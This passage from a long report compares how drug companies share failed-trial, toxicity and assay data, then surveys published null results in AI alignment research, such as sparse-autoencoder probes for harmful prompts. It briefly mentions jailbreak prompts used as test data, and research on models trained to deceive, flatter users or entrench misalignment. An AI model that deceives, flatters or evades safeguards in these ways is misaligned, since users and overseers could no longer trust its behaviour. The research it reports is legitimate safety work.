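Solanezumab allows an unusually direct comparison between data sharing from a company's own trials and from one with public funding. C-Path's database mainly has the placebo patients from the trials Lilly ran itself. Data on patients who took the drug are available from the trial that the NIH helped to fund, to anyone whose request the trial team approves. Public money, its rules and a plan made before the trial began probably explain most of the difference. Lilly also had less to protect by the time those data were shared, since solanezumab had failed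 repeatedly.

Sharing A4's data was expensive. Preparing the first release took a team of specialists more than a year, and Jimenez-Maggiora and colleagues say it is unclear who will pay to maintain such datasets in the long run.

### When researchers ask for treatment arms

Companies release treatment-arm data from some trials through websites such as Vivli and Yale University's YODA project, which check requests and let researchers analyse the records. In *Pooling Alzheimer's disease clinical trial data to develop personalized medicine approaches*, Dubbelman, Vromen and colleagues (2024) tried to use these data to test whether any group of patients had responded to drugs that failed overall.

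Getting access to the trial data took from February 2020 to December 2021, more than half of a three-year grant. Lawyers on each side argued over liability and whether Dutch or American law should apply. The Dutch side took nine months to sign the agreement, and the other party took another eight. Two sponsors' trials remained unavailable for legal reasons, and four more trials for other reasons. One sponsor agreed to share a trial, but the data never arrived.

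The team ended up with six trials of three drugs from Lilly, GSK and Boehringer Ingelheim, covering 3,170 patients. One of the drugs was semagacestat, so outsiders can now get the kind of data that Alzforum had wanted companies to share. But the trials were hard to combine because they lasted from 8 to 88 weeks and used different tests. Only 212 patients had spinal fluid results for tau, and it was unclear from the documents how the laboratories had measured it. Researchers could not combine records from different websites unless someone arranged a transfer.

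Their analysis found no type of patient who responded better. This is weak evidence that no such patients exist, because more than 80% of the patients came from the two semagacestat trials. The analysis was close to a study of one harmful drug, with a few hundred patients from other trials added.

Dubbelman and colleagues concluded that, for now, the results of pooling do not justify the effort. They also considered C-Path's database and called it an admirable example of combining trials, but said that its lack of drug names and protocols made it unsuitable for studying treatment effects. They ask companies to do the following:

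- release patient-level data from both arms once a trial has closed and its results are published;
- let approved researchers download the data, as A4 does;
- use one website, or make each trial available on all of them;
- include a common set of tests and biological measurements in every trial.

They argue that companies owe this to the patients who volunteered, and that a company might even find a group of patients to whom it could sell a failed drug. If it looked at enough groups, it could find one by chance, so it would still need a new trial to confirm the finding.

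### Treatment-arm sharing in 2025 and 2026

Access has improved since Dubbelman and colleagues began, though companies still decide case by case. C-Path's list now includes a failed AbbVie trial of an antibody against tau, again with data from all 453 patients. The list cites a November 2025 paper on that trial, so C-Path has updated it since then.

Some companies promise access to trial data in advance. The registry entry for a GSK trial in early Alzheimer's disease, CTIS's *Efficacy and Safety of GSK4527226*, says that qualified researchers may request anonymised patient-level data through GSK's website. Public funders have had some effect on data sharing beyond A4. *Safety and efficacy of crenezumab in cognitively unimpaired carriers*, which reports an NIH-supported trial of the antibody in a Colombian family with inherited Alzheimer's, says that the researchers will make the data and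 samples available to people designing later prevention trials.

A promise to share trial data does not guarantee that other researchers can access it. *Data sharing in neurodegenerative disease research* cites a study of trials of all kinds published in three leading medical journals. Of 89 papers whose authors said they had put patient-level data in a secure repository, only 17 had done so.

| Arrangement | Treatment arms | Can users tell which drug? | Why the data are shared |
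|---|---|---|---|
| C-Path | A few | No | Companies volunteer them |
| ADNI | None | No drug tested | Condition of a joint project |
| A4 | Yes, since 2024 | Yes | NIH policy and the team's own plan |
| Vivli, YODA and similar sites | Yes, for some trials | Yes | Companies agree to requests |

### Has pooling reduced duplicated failure?

Nobody seems to have counted the trials that companies cancelled or redesigned because of C-Path's simulator. The regulators' decisions show that the tool is scientifically sound for its purpose, and the requests and papers show that researchers want the data, but none of this shows that companies stopped repeating each other's failures.

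The case for the simulator starts with how often Alzheimer's drugs fail. *Effective Data Sharing as a Conduit for Advancing Medical Product Development* cites a failure rate of 99.6% for 2002 to 2012 and suggests that poor trial design may have hidden some useful effects. If so, better designs would have rescued good drugs, which is a different benefit from warning companies away from drugs that don't work. Nobody knows how many of the failures were due to design.

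C-Path's control-arm data probably reduce one kind of duplication, since each company no longer has to work out for itself how untreated patients decline. The data could also stop a few companies from repeating a trial because of a misleading subgroup or from blaming the placebo group for the result and trying again. A researcher could look for both effects by comparing trial designs before and after 2013, but the comparison would be difficult because trials also moved to earlier disease and new scales in those years.

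Counting trials does not show how many were needless repeats. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* classifies 497 phase II and III Alzheimer's trials from 2010 to 2026 by how the drug works, although it gives the total as 567 elsewhere. Amyloid was the target in 153 of the 497. Two antibodies against amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, eventually slowed the disease in large trials, and companies that had given up on amyloid after the first ten failures would have missed them. To find out which of the 153 trials repeated an approach that an earlier trial had already tested properly, a researcher would need the treatment-arm records, with the drugs' names and doses.

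## Sharing data on failed compounds through eTOX and MELLODDY

Companies drop most failed compounds after tests on proteins, cells or animals, before any patient takes them. Rivals therefore learn little about these compounds from results registries, rejection letters or pools of trial data like the one in Alzheimer's disease. Briggs, Cases and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* that about 35% of drug projects fail because of toxicity found in animal studies.

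Two European projects have tried to make data on failed compounds useful to competitors. eTOX collected companies' old animal studies in one database. MELLODDY trained a shared model on companies' laboratory results without gathering them in one place. Both projects belonged to the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry's trade federation.

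### Why the studies stayed in the archives

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it doses animals for days or weeks and then examines their blood and organs. If it finds serious harm, it may drop the compound and file the report away. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) explains that companies rarely publish these reports because they may still be working on related compounds, and because journals have little interest in routine toxicology. A dropped compound can also become valuable again if it turns out to be useful for another disease.

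The companies themselves could not easily use the reports, since most were on paper or in scanned files. When eTOX began, none of the 13 participating companies could say which kind of liver damage was most common in its own rat studies.

eTOX ran from January 2010 to December 2016 with €18.7 million in total funding. Its members included AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and Sanofi, along with universities and small software firms.

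### From the archive to a shared database

Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit, acted as the trusted intermediary. It had already run exchanges of toxicity data among drug companies. Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe how a report got into the database:

1. The company chose a report and obtained permission to release it. In most companies, research heads and the patent department had to approve each compound or report separately.
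2. The company or a contractor copied the results into a standard format, including doses, animals, blood tests and findings in each organ.
3. The company checked the work and sent it to Lhasa over a secure connection, with confidential information in a separate file.
4. Lhasa checked the entries and kept the confidential files in a separate database.
5. Specialists matched the original wording to standard terms. They eventually reduced 105,000 different descriptions of findings to 7,300.

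After three years the eTOX database held only 160 compounds, but it had 1,403 by August 2014. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* that the final database contained 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, with nearly nine million data points. The FDA had approved about 20% of the compounds. Many of the others had failed, though some were probably still in development or on sale elsewhere.

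### Graded access and masked structures

Each company decided how much to disclose about each compound:

| Class | What other members could see | Who could see the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Structure and all results, which outsiders could also request | Nothing withheld |
| Non-confidential | Structure and toxicity results | Not applicable |
| Confidential | Toxicity results, without the structure or the drug's intended action | The owner, Lhasa, and model builders who signed a secrecy agreement |
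| Private | Nothing | The owner, which could use the data to test the project's models |

The project also planned to mask some structures by converting them into numerical descriptions of their chemical properties. Researchers can train a model on these numbers, but nobody should be able to work out the molecule's structure from them, and every partner signed an agreement not to try.

In 2012, eTOX expected that companies could fully share only about 20% of the data sets. By the end of the project, members could see the structures of 75% of the compounds in the database. The two figures aren't directly comparable because companies could keep any compound out of the database, but they suggest that companies became more willing to share. Sanz and colleagues attribute this to legal agreements, the trusted intermediary, security measures, and trust that grew as people worked together. They also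 mention outside pressure to share data and a snowball effect among the companies.

### What a company could look up

A toxicologist could draw a molecule and search for compounds that were identical to it, were similar to it or shared a fragment with it. She could also search by species, dose, organ or type of harm. Confidential compounds appeared in searches by type of harm but not in searches by structure. The project planned to install the final system inside each company's network, because others could learn what a company was working on from the structures it searched for.

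Briggs and colleagues describe a company that had two drug candidates for a target related to the prostaglandin E receptor. In rats, both lowered red cell counts and raised platelet and white cell counts. Both contained a benzoic acid group, and the company's chemists wanted to know whether removing it would prevent these effects.

The company first searched for compounds with the same benzoic acid group. Only 18% of them had caused blood-related effects, compared with 26% of all compounds in the database, so the group did not seem to be responsible. This was weak evidence because only 1.1% of the compounds, or about 13 at most, had the group. The 18% therefore represents about two compounds, and one or two more with blood-related effects would have reversed the comparison.

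A second search, for the same pattern of blood changes, was more informative. It found 20 compounds. Two of them resembled the company's candidates, but had a different ring in place of the benzene ring, and they blocked a related receptor. The changes had also occurred in dogs. The harm therefore probably came from the drugs' action on the receptor, and changing the benzoic acid group was unlikely to fix it. The company learned this without testing any more animals.

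The company saw that similar drugs had caused the same harm, and at what doses. This comes close to learning about a rival's failed drug, although the results did not show whether the owner had dropped the drugs because of that harm.

The published search results also include the strain of rat, Alpk:APfSD. "Alpk" refers to Alderley Park, which was then AstraZeneca's research site in England, so the compounds may well have been AstraZeneca's. The owner had chosen to share them, but a routine detail like this can identify a company.

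Another member found that more than 15% of the compounds in the database had a target that other companies had already worked on. If two different molecules for one target cause the same harm, the target is the likely cause, but if only one does, the company may be able to keep the target and change the molecule.

### How well the toxicity predictions worked

Besides the database, eTOX built nearly 200 models that predict a compound's properties from its structure. None of the 74 models it had in 2014 used the companies' old reports. The reports were hard to use because companies had designed each study to find a safe dose for one compound. If one company gave rats 50 mg per kilogram for two weeks and another gave dogs 5 mg for three months, a finding of no liver damage would mean something different in each case. Liver damage also has many causes, which a single model cannot easily cover.

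By the end of the project, only 12 of the models predicted organ damage in living animals. Another 97 dealt with safety pharmacology, which covers unwanted effects on vital functions such as heart rhythm. Sanz and colleagues say that companies used the system daily for early safety assessment, but they report no overall accuracy for the models.

Damaged liver cells release an enzyme called ALT, so toxicologists measure it in the blood to detect liver damage. Briggs and colleagues compared ALT results with what pathologists saw under the microscope. ALT was abnormal for 135 of the 341 compounds that had affected the liver (40%), and for 14% of those that had not. Counting a compound as suspect if either ALT or a second enzyme was abnormal raised detection to 48%. These figures measure the limits of blood tests in animals, not how well a computer can predict harm from a compound's structure.

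The better-documented benefit is therefore the ability to look up earlier compounds. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects companies stopped or redesigned because of the database.

### eTRANSAFE and the data companies could not release

A successor project, eTRANSAFE, ran from 2017 to 2023, again with 13 drug companies. It aimed to learn which kinds of harm in animals predict harm in people. Companies contributed records of individual animals, whereas eTOX had mostly collected group results.

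Companies donated data faster than before, but *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that at the project's midpoint the other members could not see 91% of it, mainly for legal reasons. The project responded with partial sharing, in which a company releases a study's results but withholds the compound's name and structure, its target, the disease and the company's identity.

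Partial sharing gives a rival much less information, but Pognan and colleagues see several uses for it. Researchers can study which species are most sensitive to a type of harm without knowing what the compounds are. A company that finds a rare effect can ask the compound's owner, through the project, to disclose more in confidence. If the owner later decides that the data are no longer sensitive, they are already in the system.

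Companies shared data on control animals most freely, because nobody can link an untreated rat to a particular drug. C-Path found the same pattern with data on placebo patients. In eTRANSAFE, five companies began pooling control data from four-week rat studies, hoping that "virtual" control animals could eventually replace some live ones.

In *eTRANSAFE*, Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report a final total of almost 10,000 studies but do not say how many included the compound's identity. They say many of the companies now use the project's software daily. Their example is a comparison of four cancer drugs, which suggested that rats predict severe skin reactions better than monkeys do. All four drugs are on the market, so the example does not show what rivals could learn from failed compounds.

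### Why toxicity is easier to share than efficacy

Sanz and colleagues say companies can collaborate on safety because they compete mainly in other areas. In the invented example at the start, firm A loses money by disclosing its dead end because firm B moves into A's new line of research. If A discloses only that a chemical fragment damages the liver, B will probably change its molecule and continue its current line of research. A loses little and can expect similar warnings in return.

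Sharing efficacy data could harm the owner more than sharing toxicity data. Efficacy data can show which targets respond to drugs, which disease a company is working on, and how far its molecules have progressed. The companies in eTRANSAFE considered the structure, target and disease the most sensitive parts of a study.

But the companies also withheld data on some toxic effects, particularly rare ones and those related to how the drug works. News that blocking a target damages the heart can redirect a rival's research as much as a failed efficacy trial can. Companies therefore have more reason to withhold evidence against a target than toxicity data about a particular molecule or fragment.

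Old data is also easier to share, because a company loses less by disclosing a compound it no longer needs. Many of the eTOX reports concerned old projects. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* says that companies are often unwilling to share even failed compounds. eTOX shows that some will share them if they have enough control over what others see and several years to make the arrangements.

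### How federated learning works

MELLODDY used data that companies would have been much less likely to put in a shared database. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how ten drug companies used measurements they had collected over decades. Most came from assays, laboratory tests of what a compound does, such as whether it blocks an enzyme.

Most compounds are inactive in a typical assay. Companies rarely publish these negative results, but a model can only learn what makes a compound active by comparing active compounds with inactive ones.

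Federated learning trains a shared model on data that never leave their owners' computers. MELLODDY's model had a shared part and a private final layer for each company. The shared part turned a chemical structure into a list of useful features, and the final layer used those features to predict results in that company's own assays. Training went roughly as follows:

1. All the companies converted their structures into the same numerical format and started with the same shared part.
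2. Each company ran some of its compounds through the model and compared the predictions with its own results, including those for inactive compounds.
3. Its computers calculated how to adjust the model to reduce the errors.
4. The company adjusted its final layer privately and sent out only the proposed changes to the shared part, in protected form.
5. A central system combined the changes from all ten companies, and every company received the same updated shared part.
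6. The companies repeated steps 2 to 5 many times.

In symbols, let h(x) be the features that the shared part produces for compound x. Company k predicts the chance that x is active in its assay j as:

p = σ(w · h(x))

Here w is the set of weights for assay j in the company's final layer, and σ converts any number into a probability. If θ stands for all the numbers in the shared part, and g₁ to g₁₀ are the changes that would increase each company's error fastest, a simple version of the update is:

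θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀) / 10

The constant η sets the size of each step. Only the g values leave the companies, and w never does.

A single company's g could still give something away, so the system should see only the total. One standard way to do this is for each pair of companies to agree on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Here is an invented example with three companies and one number in the model:

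| Company | True change | Secret numbers applied | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | +5, −2 | 3.4 |
| B | −0.1 | −5, +7 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.3 | +2, −7 | −4.7 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the total is correct although none of the three messages shows a company's true change.

Secrecy also made testing harder. A model looks better than it is if its test compounds closely resemble those it trained on, and with ten companies, one company's test compound may resemble another's training compound. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies could not compare all their structures to find such cases, because even a list of which compounds resembled each other would have been sensitive. They needed a splitting method that each company could apply without seeing the others' compounds.

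### How much the ten companies gained

The companies' data covered more than 21 million compounds and 40,000 assays, with over 2.6 billion measurements, so they had tested only about 0.3% of the possible compound-assay pairs. The model can help predict the missing results because compounds that behave alike in some assays often behave alike in others.

According to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, shared training gave all ten companies better models than they had trained alone, but the improvements were modest. On the main measure, it closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one for models that predicted whether a compound was active, and 2% for those that predicted how active it was.

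The companies' own models for predicting activity scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. For one that scored 0.70, closing 4% of the gap would raise the score to:

0.70 + 0.04 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.712

The models that predicted the strength of the effect usually scored 0.3 to 0.4, so a gain of 2% would raise a score of 0.35 to 0.363. Neither improvement would transform a research programme, but a small gain may still be useful to a company that screens millions of compounds.

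The median gain was larger, at 12%, on a measure of how often a model can make a definite prediction at a chosen confidence level. This fits the idea that rivals' data help most with compounds unlike those a company has already tested.

Federated learning also addresses two problems that make negative results hard to trade. A company doesn't have to judge the value of a rival's data before seeing it, because it never sees the data. It can also test the improved model on its own data that was held out from training. But if one partner contributed careless measurements, the others would have trouble tracing the damage, since they see only the combined model updates.

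### What the model does not tell a rival

Suppose company A tested 5,000 compounds against a target, found none that was safe, and gave up. Company B later starts work on the same target. If both took part in MELLODDY, A's results may have improved the shared part of B's model, so B might avoid making some compounds that would have failed. But B would not learn that A had worked on the target and given up, or why.

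B's model also makes predictions only for B's own assays. If B has never tested anything against the target, its model has no final layer for that target, so A's work gives B no direct prediction. In eTOX, by contrast, B could search for the target and find A's toxicity studies if A had disclosed them.

The assays also cannot show whether a target matters in a disease. The BACE inhibitors lowered amyloid as their makers intended, but a model that perfectly predicted that drop would not have predicted that the patients would get worse. MELLODDY could reduce repeated failures in the search for a suitable molecule, but it would do little to prevent expensive failures in phase II and III trials.

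### Could a model leak its training data?

Federated learning keeps each company's data in-house, but the finished model may reveal something about that data. Models often make more confident predictions about examples they were trained on than about new ones, so an attacker who suspects that a rival tested a certain compound could run it through the model and look for unusual confidence. This is called a membership inference attack.

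How much the attacker learns depends on how strongly the model remembers its training data. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival tested the compound, and the model is highly confident about 90% of the compounds it trained on. Suppose it is also highly confident about 30% of similar compounds that it has never seen. If it is highly confident about this one, the chance that a rival tested it becomes:

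(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 3%

If the model were highly confident about only 1% of unseen compounds, the same result would raise the chance to about 48%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a model that memorises its data is much riskier than one that learns general patterns.

A MELLODDY partner would have had a harder time than this attacker, because it did not have its rivals' final layers and so could not see their predictions. The attacker would also need to guess a compound's structure first, and even a successful attack would show only that one of nine other companies had probably tested it. A company can reduce the risk further by adding random noise to its updates, though this usually makes the model less accurate.

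Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, tried a simpler method that companies can inspect. BASF, Merck Healthcare, Novartis and Sanofi each trained a model to predict the results of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a chemical causes mutations. They then exchanged the models as readable text files, without any chemical structures, and combined the predictions. Users could treat a compound as suspect if any of the four models flagged it or, if they were less cautious, only if a majority did.

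The paper's claim that the exported file contains "no trace of the training series" is too strong, because the file includes the average value of each chemical feature the model uses. Many of these features record whether a molecule contains a certain fragment, so the average shows roughly how common that fragment is among the company's compounds. The averages are unlikely to expose a single molecule in a large collection, but they could reveal a company's chemical preferences. The four companies evidently accepted this risk, because they put the models in a public repository.

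The combined models did slightly better than the best single company's model and much better than the worst, so a company with excellent data may gain little from joining, although its partners benefit a lot. Mutagenicity is also an easy case for sharing, because every company wants to avoid it and none expects to profit from knowing more about it than its rivals.

### Shared models in 2025 and 2026

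Drug companies have since used federated learning to improve models of how molecules fit together. OpenFold3 is an openly available AI model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, including how a drug might bind to one. Apheris, a Berlin software company, runs the AI Structural Biology network, in which companies train OpenFold3 further on their private data.

AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were the first to join the OpenFold3 project. Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) announced that Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda had joined them, with a laboratory at Columbia University as a partner. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* says the five companies trained the model in under ten weeks and describes the result as state of the art, though Apheris has an interest in making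 these claims because it sells the technology.

| Project | Drug companies | Data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 training | AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda | Protein structures |
| Apheris' later federated network | Four founding partners | Protein structures, measurements of binding and potency, and large-scale screening results |
| TuneLab | Lilly and the companies that use its models | The users' own data |
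| FAITE | Five, in a pilot | Data on biologics, such as antibodies |

The OpenFold3 project's data probably contained little information about failures. Laboratories usually determine the structure of a drug bound to its protein only if the drug binds, so they rarely produce structures for inactive compounds. Apheris' *FEDERATED NETWORK* describes a broader collection for the later project, including screening results, which should contain many inactive compounds, as MELLODDY's data did.

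*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a more direct trade, Lilly's TuneLab. Lilly lets other companies use some of its machine-learning models, and in return they let it train the models on their data. Aliza Apple, who heads TuneLab, says that improving the models is "the entire premise of the project". A small company can get useful predictions without building a large dataset of its own, and the data it contributes includes any failures it has recorded.

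Unlike Lhasa, a neutral intermediary, Lilly develops drugs itself and may compete with the companies that use its models. Those companies have to trust both the technical protections and Lilly's terms.

FAITE, whose members include Amgen, is testing whether companies can use federated learning for biologics. Marti Head of Amgen says that companies often generate data on biologics under different conditions and in different formats, which makes it hard for one model to learn from all of them. Federated learning doesn't remove this problem. eTOX needed specialists to read and standardise 105,000 descriptions, whereas companies that keep their data private must agree on common standards without seeing each other's records.

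## Published null results in AI alignment

AI companies have nothing like a trial registry for alignment research, so a failed experiment becomes public only if the researchers choose to write it up. In March 2025, for example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular method, had done worse than a much simpler method at a practical task, and that the team was moving its effort to other work. They posted the report on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read, because they did not think the material suited a formal paper.

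Sparse autoencoders are a tool used in interpretability research, which tries to work out what an AI model is doing from its internal activity. The Google DeepMind team had invested heavily in them. In an April 2024 update, the team gave its two main goals as scaling them to larger models and doing more basic research on them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word. People can rarely interpret a single number on its own. Many researchers think the list is a mix of patterns, each representing a concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to separate them.

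Suppose the list had only three numbers, (2, 1, 3), and the autoencoder had learned the patterns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), among many others. It could then describe the list as:

2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3)

The first pattern, or feature, has strength 2, the second has strength 1, and the rest have strength 0. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and guess what it stands for. If the first feature is strong mainly at question marks, they might label it "question".

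In general, let x be the list, d₁, d₂ and so on the patterns, and f₁, f₂ and so on their strengths. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

|x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ × (number of features with a strength above zero)

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the list, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In one of the team's experiments, the autoencoder had about 131,000 features.

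Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so it might find some they had not thought of. Some hoped it would eventually give a complete list of the concepts a model uses, including any involved in deceiving people.

### The test on harmful prompts

No one knows which concepts a model uses, so researchers cannot check an autoencoder's features against the truth. Smith and colleagues instead tested whether the features helped detect when a user is asking for help with something harmful, a task that matters in its own right.

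The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model, and 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some of the harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that had not appeared in training.

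The simple method was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the model's list by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results to get a score. The autoencoder version did the same with the strengths of one or a few features. The team expected this version to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts has fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns.

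The table reports AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Prompts like those in training | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training prompts | Below the linear probe |
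| 5 to 20 features | Close to perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activity | 0.002 lower than on the original | 0.048 lower than on the original |

The last row shows that the autoencoder lost information about harmful intent when it rebuilt the model's activity. If the differences are in AUROC, as they seem to be, a probe on the rebuilt activity would misrank about one in 20 pairs of new prompts, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary linear probe.

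The team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. Several variations on the extra training made no detectable difference, though the team noted that its setup might have been too noisy to detect one.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

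### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. Or the model may use such concepts, but current autoencoders miss or blur them. In drug development, the first problem would be like a bad target and the second like a weak drug. The team guessed that both problems contributed.

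It stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and named three other directions, including comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. It kept the autoencoders as a tool for exploring odd behaviour and faulty data, and said further work on their known flaws would be worthwhile.

Besides the failed test, the team's stated reasons included other groups' negative results on steering models and on making them forget dangerous knowledge, and the lack of convincing successes after so much work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had just found that linear probes also beat autoencoders at detecting deception.

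Another company could learn much more from this post than from a registry record of a failed drug trial. It reports the model, the data, the size of the gap, the fixes that did not work and the team's doubts about its own reasoning. It also shows rivals that they can monitor prompts with linear probes, which take little compute. Publishing it probably did Google little commercial harm, because no company sells sparse autoencoders.

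### How strong the evidence is

The test covered one concept in one model. The linear probe was also nearly perfect, so the autoencoder could at best have matched it. A member of the team later said they would have been satisfied if the autoencoder had come a close second.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Their benchmark has 113 classification tasks and includes difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods. They seemed useful for finding mislabelled data and accidental patterns, but simpler methods did about as well there. Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind report, so the two studies are not fully independent.

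The same group had posted more favourable results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe the new results as "substantially more negative". Anyone who read only the first post would have overestimated the method.

Anthropic researchers found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse when they took each feature's highest value across the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues, who worked at a competing company, tried this and found little benefit. They publicly compared the two results and suggested that theirs differed because, in their task, the model gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's prompt.

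### Researchers who disagreed

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, accepted the results but disputed what they showed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not make a probe work better on new prompts. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, a question about interpretability in general. He also thought interpretability had never had a strong chance of helping with this task.

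A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. Team members disagreed about how much weight this one test deserved. Marks then conceded that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should probably lower their expectations, though he had never expected one himself.

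He also listed cases in which simple methods had matched interpretability tools, including some from his own work. In one, his team had used autoencoder features to stop a model from guessing people's jobs from their gender, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

Another reader objected that a linear probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, while an autoencoder has to find concepts without labels. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) develops this argument. It finds that the published failures involve concepts researchers already knew about, while the successes involve finding new ones. This fits DeepMind's experience with the question marks. But the argument is hard to test, because a researcher who discovers a concept has no known answer to check it against. The DeepMind team also wondered whether methods that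 need fewer resources might be just as good at suggesting hypotheses.

### Work on sparse autoencoders since the report

Other researchers continued to study sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which cites the DeepMind report, compares the autoencoders with random baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests researchers use to rank them. Papers from October 2026 include *Beyond SAEs*, which looks for concepts with a related technique, sparse coding, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, which trains new autoencoders and scores them on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. One of these autoencoders classified about 77% of examples correctly with a single feature and 81% with five.

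The tests that produced the negative results have become a standard way to check whether a new version of the method is better, as the DeepMind team had hoped when it chose its task. Researchers doing the later work know about the earlier results and are trying to fix the method or test it more carefully, so they are not simply duplicating the failures. Nobody has counted how many other researchers gave up on the method.

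### Other negative results from 2025 and 2026

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not a user pressures it or tries to trick it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that it reduced flattery and made jailbreaks less effective. In a June 2026 preprint, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani found that the method can also strengthen bad tendencies a model already has.

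This warning changed an experiment by another team within about two months. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026, cites it as an example of how fixing one problem can worsen another. The team therefore worked on ten problems at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse.

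Anthropic also published a null result on its blog earlier in 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as people may one day have to do with AI systems more capable than themselves. AI agents found methods that recovered up to 97% of the performance lost by using the weaker teacher, while two of the researchers had recovered 23% after a week of tuning existing methods.

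The team then tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspected they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough, since they had tried only the simplest way of asking for them. They listed other ways that might work, which a rival could use to design a better second attempt. But the null result appears in one subsection of a paper about a success, so a rival looking for failures could easily miss it.

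### Automated researchers and their failed methods

The August 2026 study produced failures in much larger numbers. Chen and colleagues set up teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, and gave each team one problem, such as deception, flattery or jailbreaks. The agents worked on small openly available models. For each attempt:

1. The agent read a shared survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents, then chose a method.
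2. It wrote a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it.
3. The system froze the paper so that the agent could not change its reasoning to fit the result.
4. Another AI model checked the code against the paper and the rules.
5. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
6. A separate program scored the result and posted it, with the code, to a forum that the whole team could read.

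The forum existed partly to stop the agents from duplicating each other's work. When the researchers removed it, the best method for flattery closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% when they kept it. They ran each version only once and treat the difference as suggestive.

By the researchers' count, the agents tried 1,601 methods across the ten problems, although the totals on the paper's charts add up to 1,660. The charts show a score for every attempt, including those that damaged the model's general abilities, but do not identify the method that produced each score. The paper describes a few methods in detail, mostly successful ones. The researchers released their code and benchmarks but did not announce a release of all the short papers with their scores.

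Some of the aggregate findings are still useful to anyone planning similar work:

| What they tried | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the agents from an experienced researcher's idea | No better than letting them choose | 30 runs of each kind |
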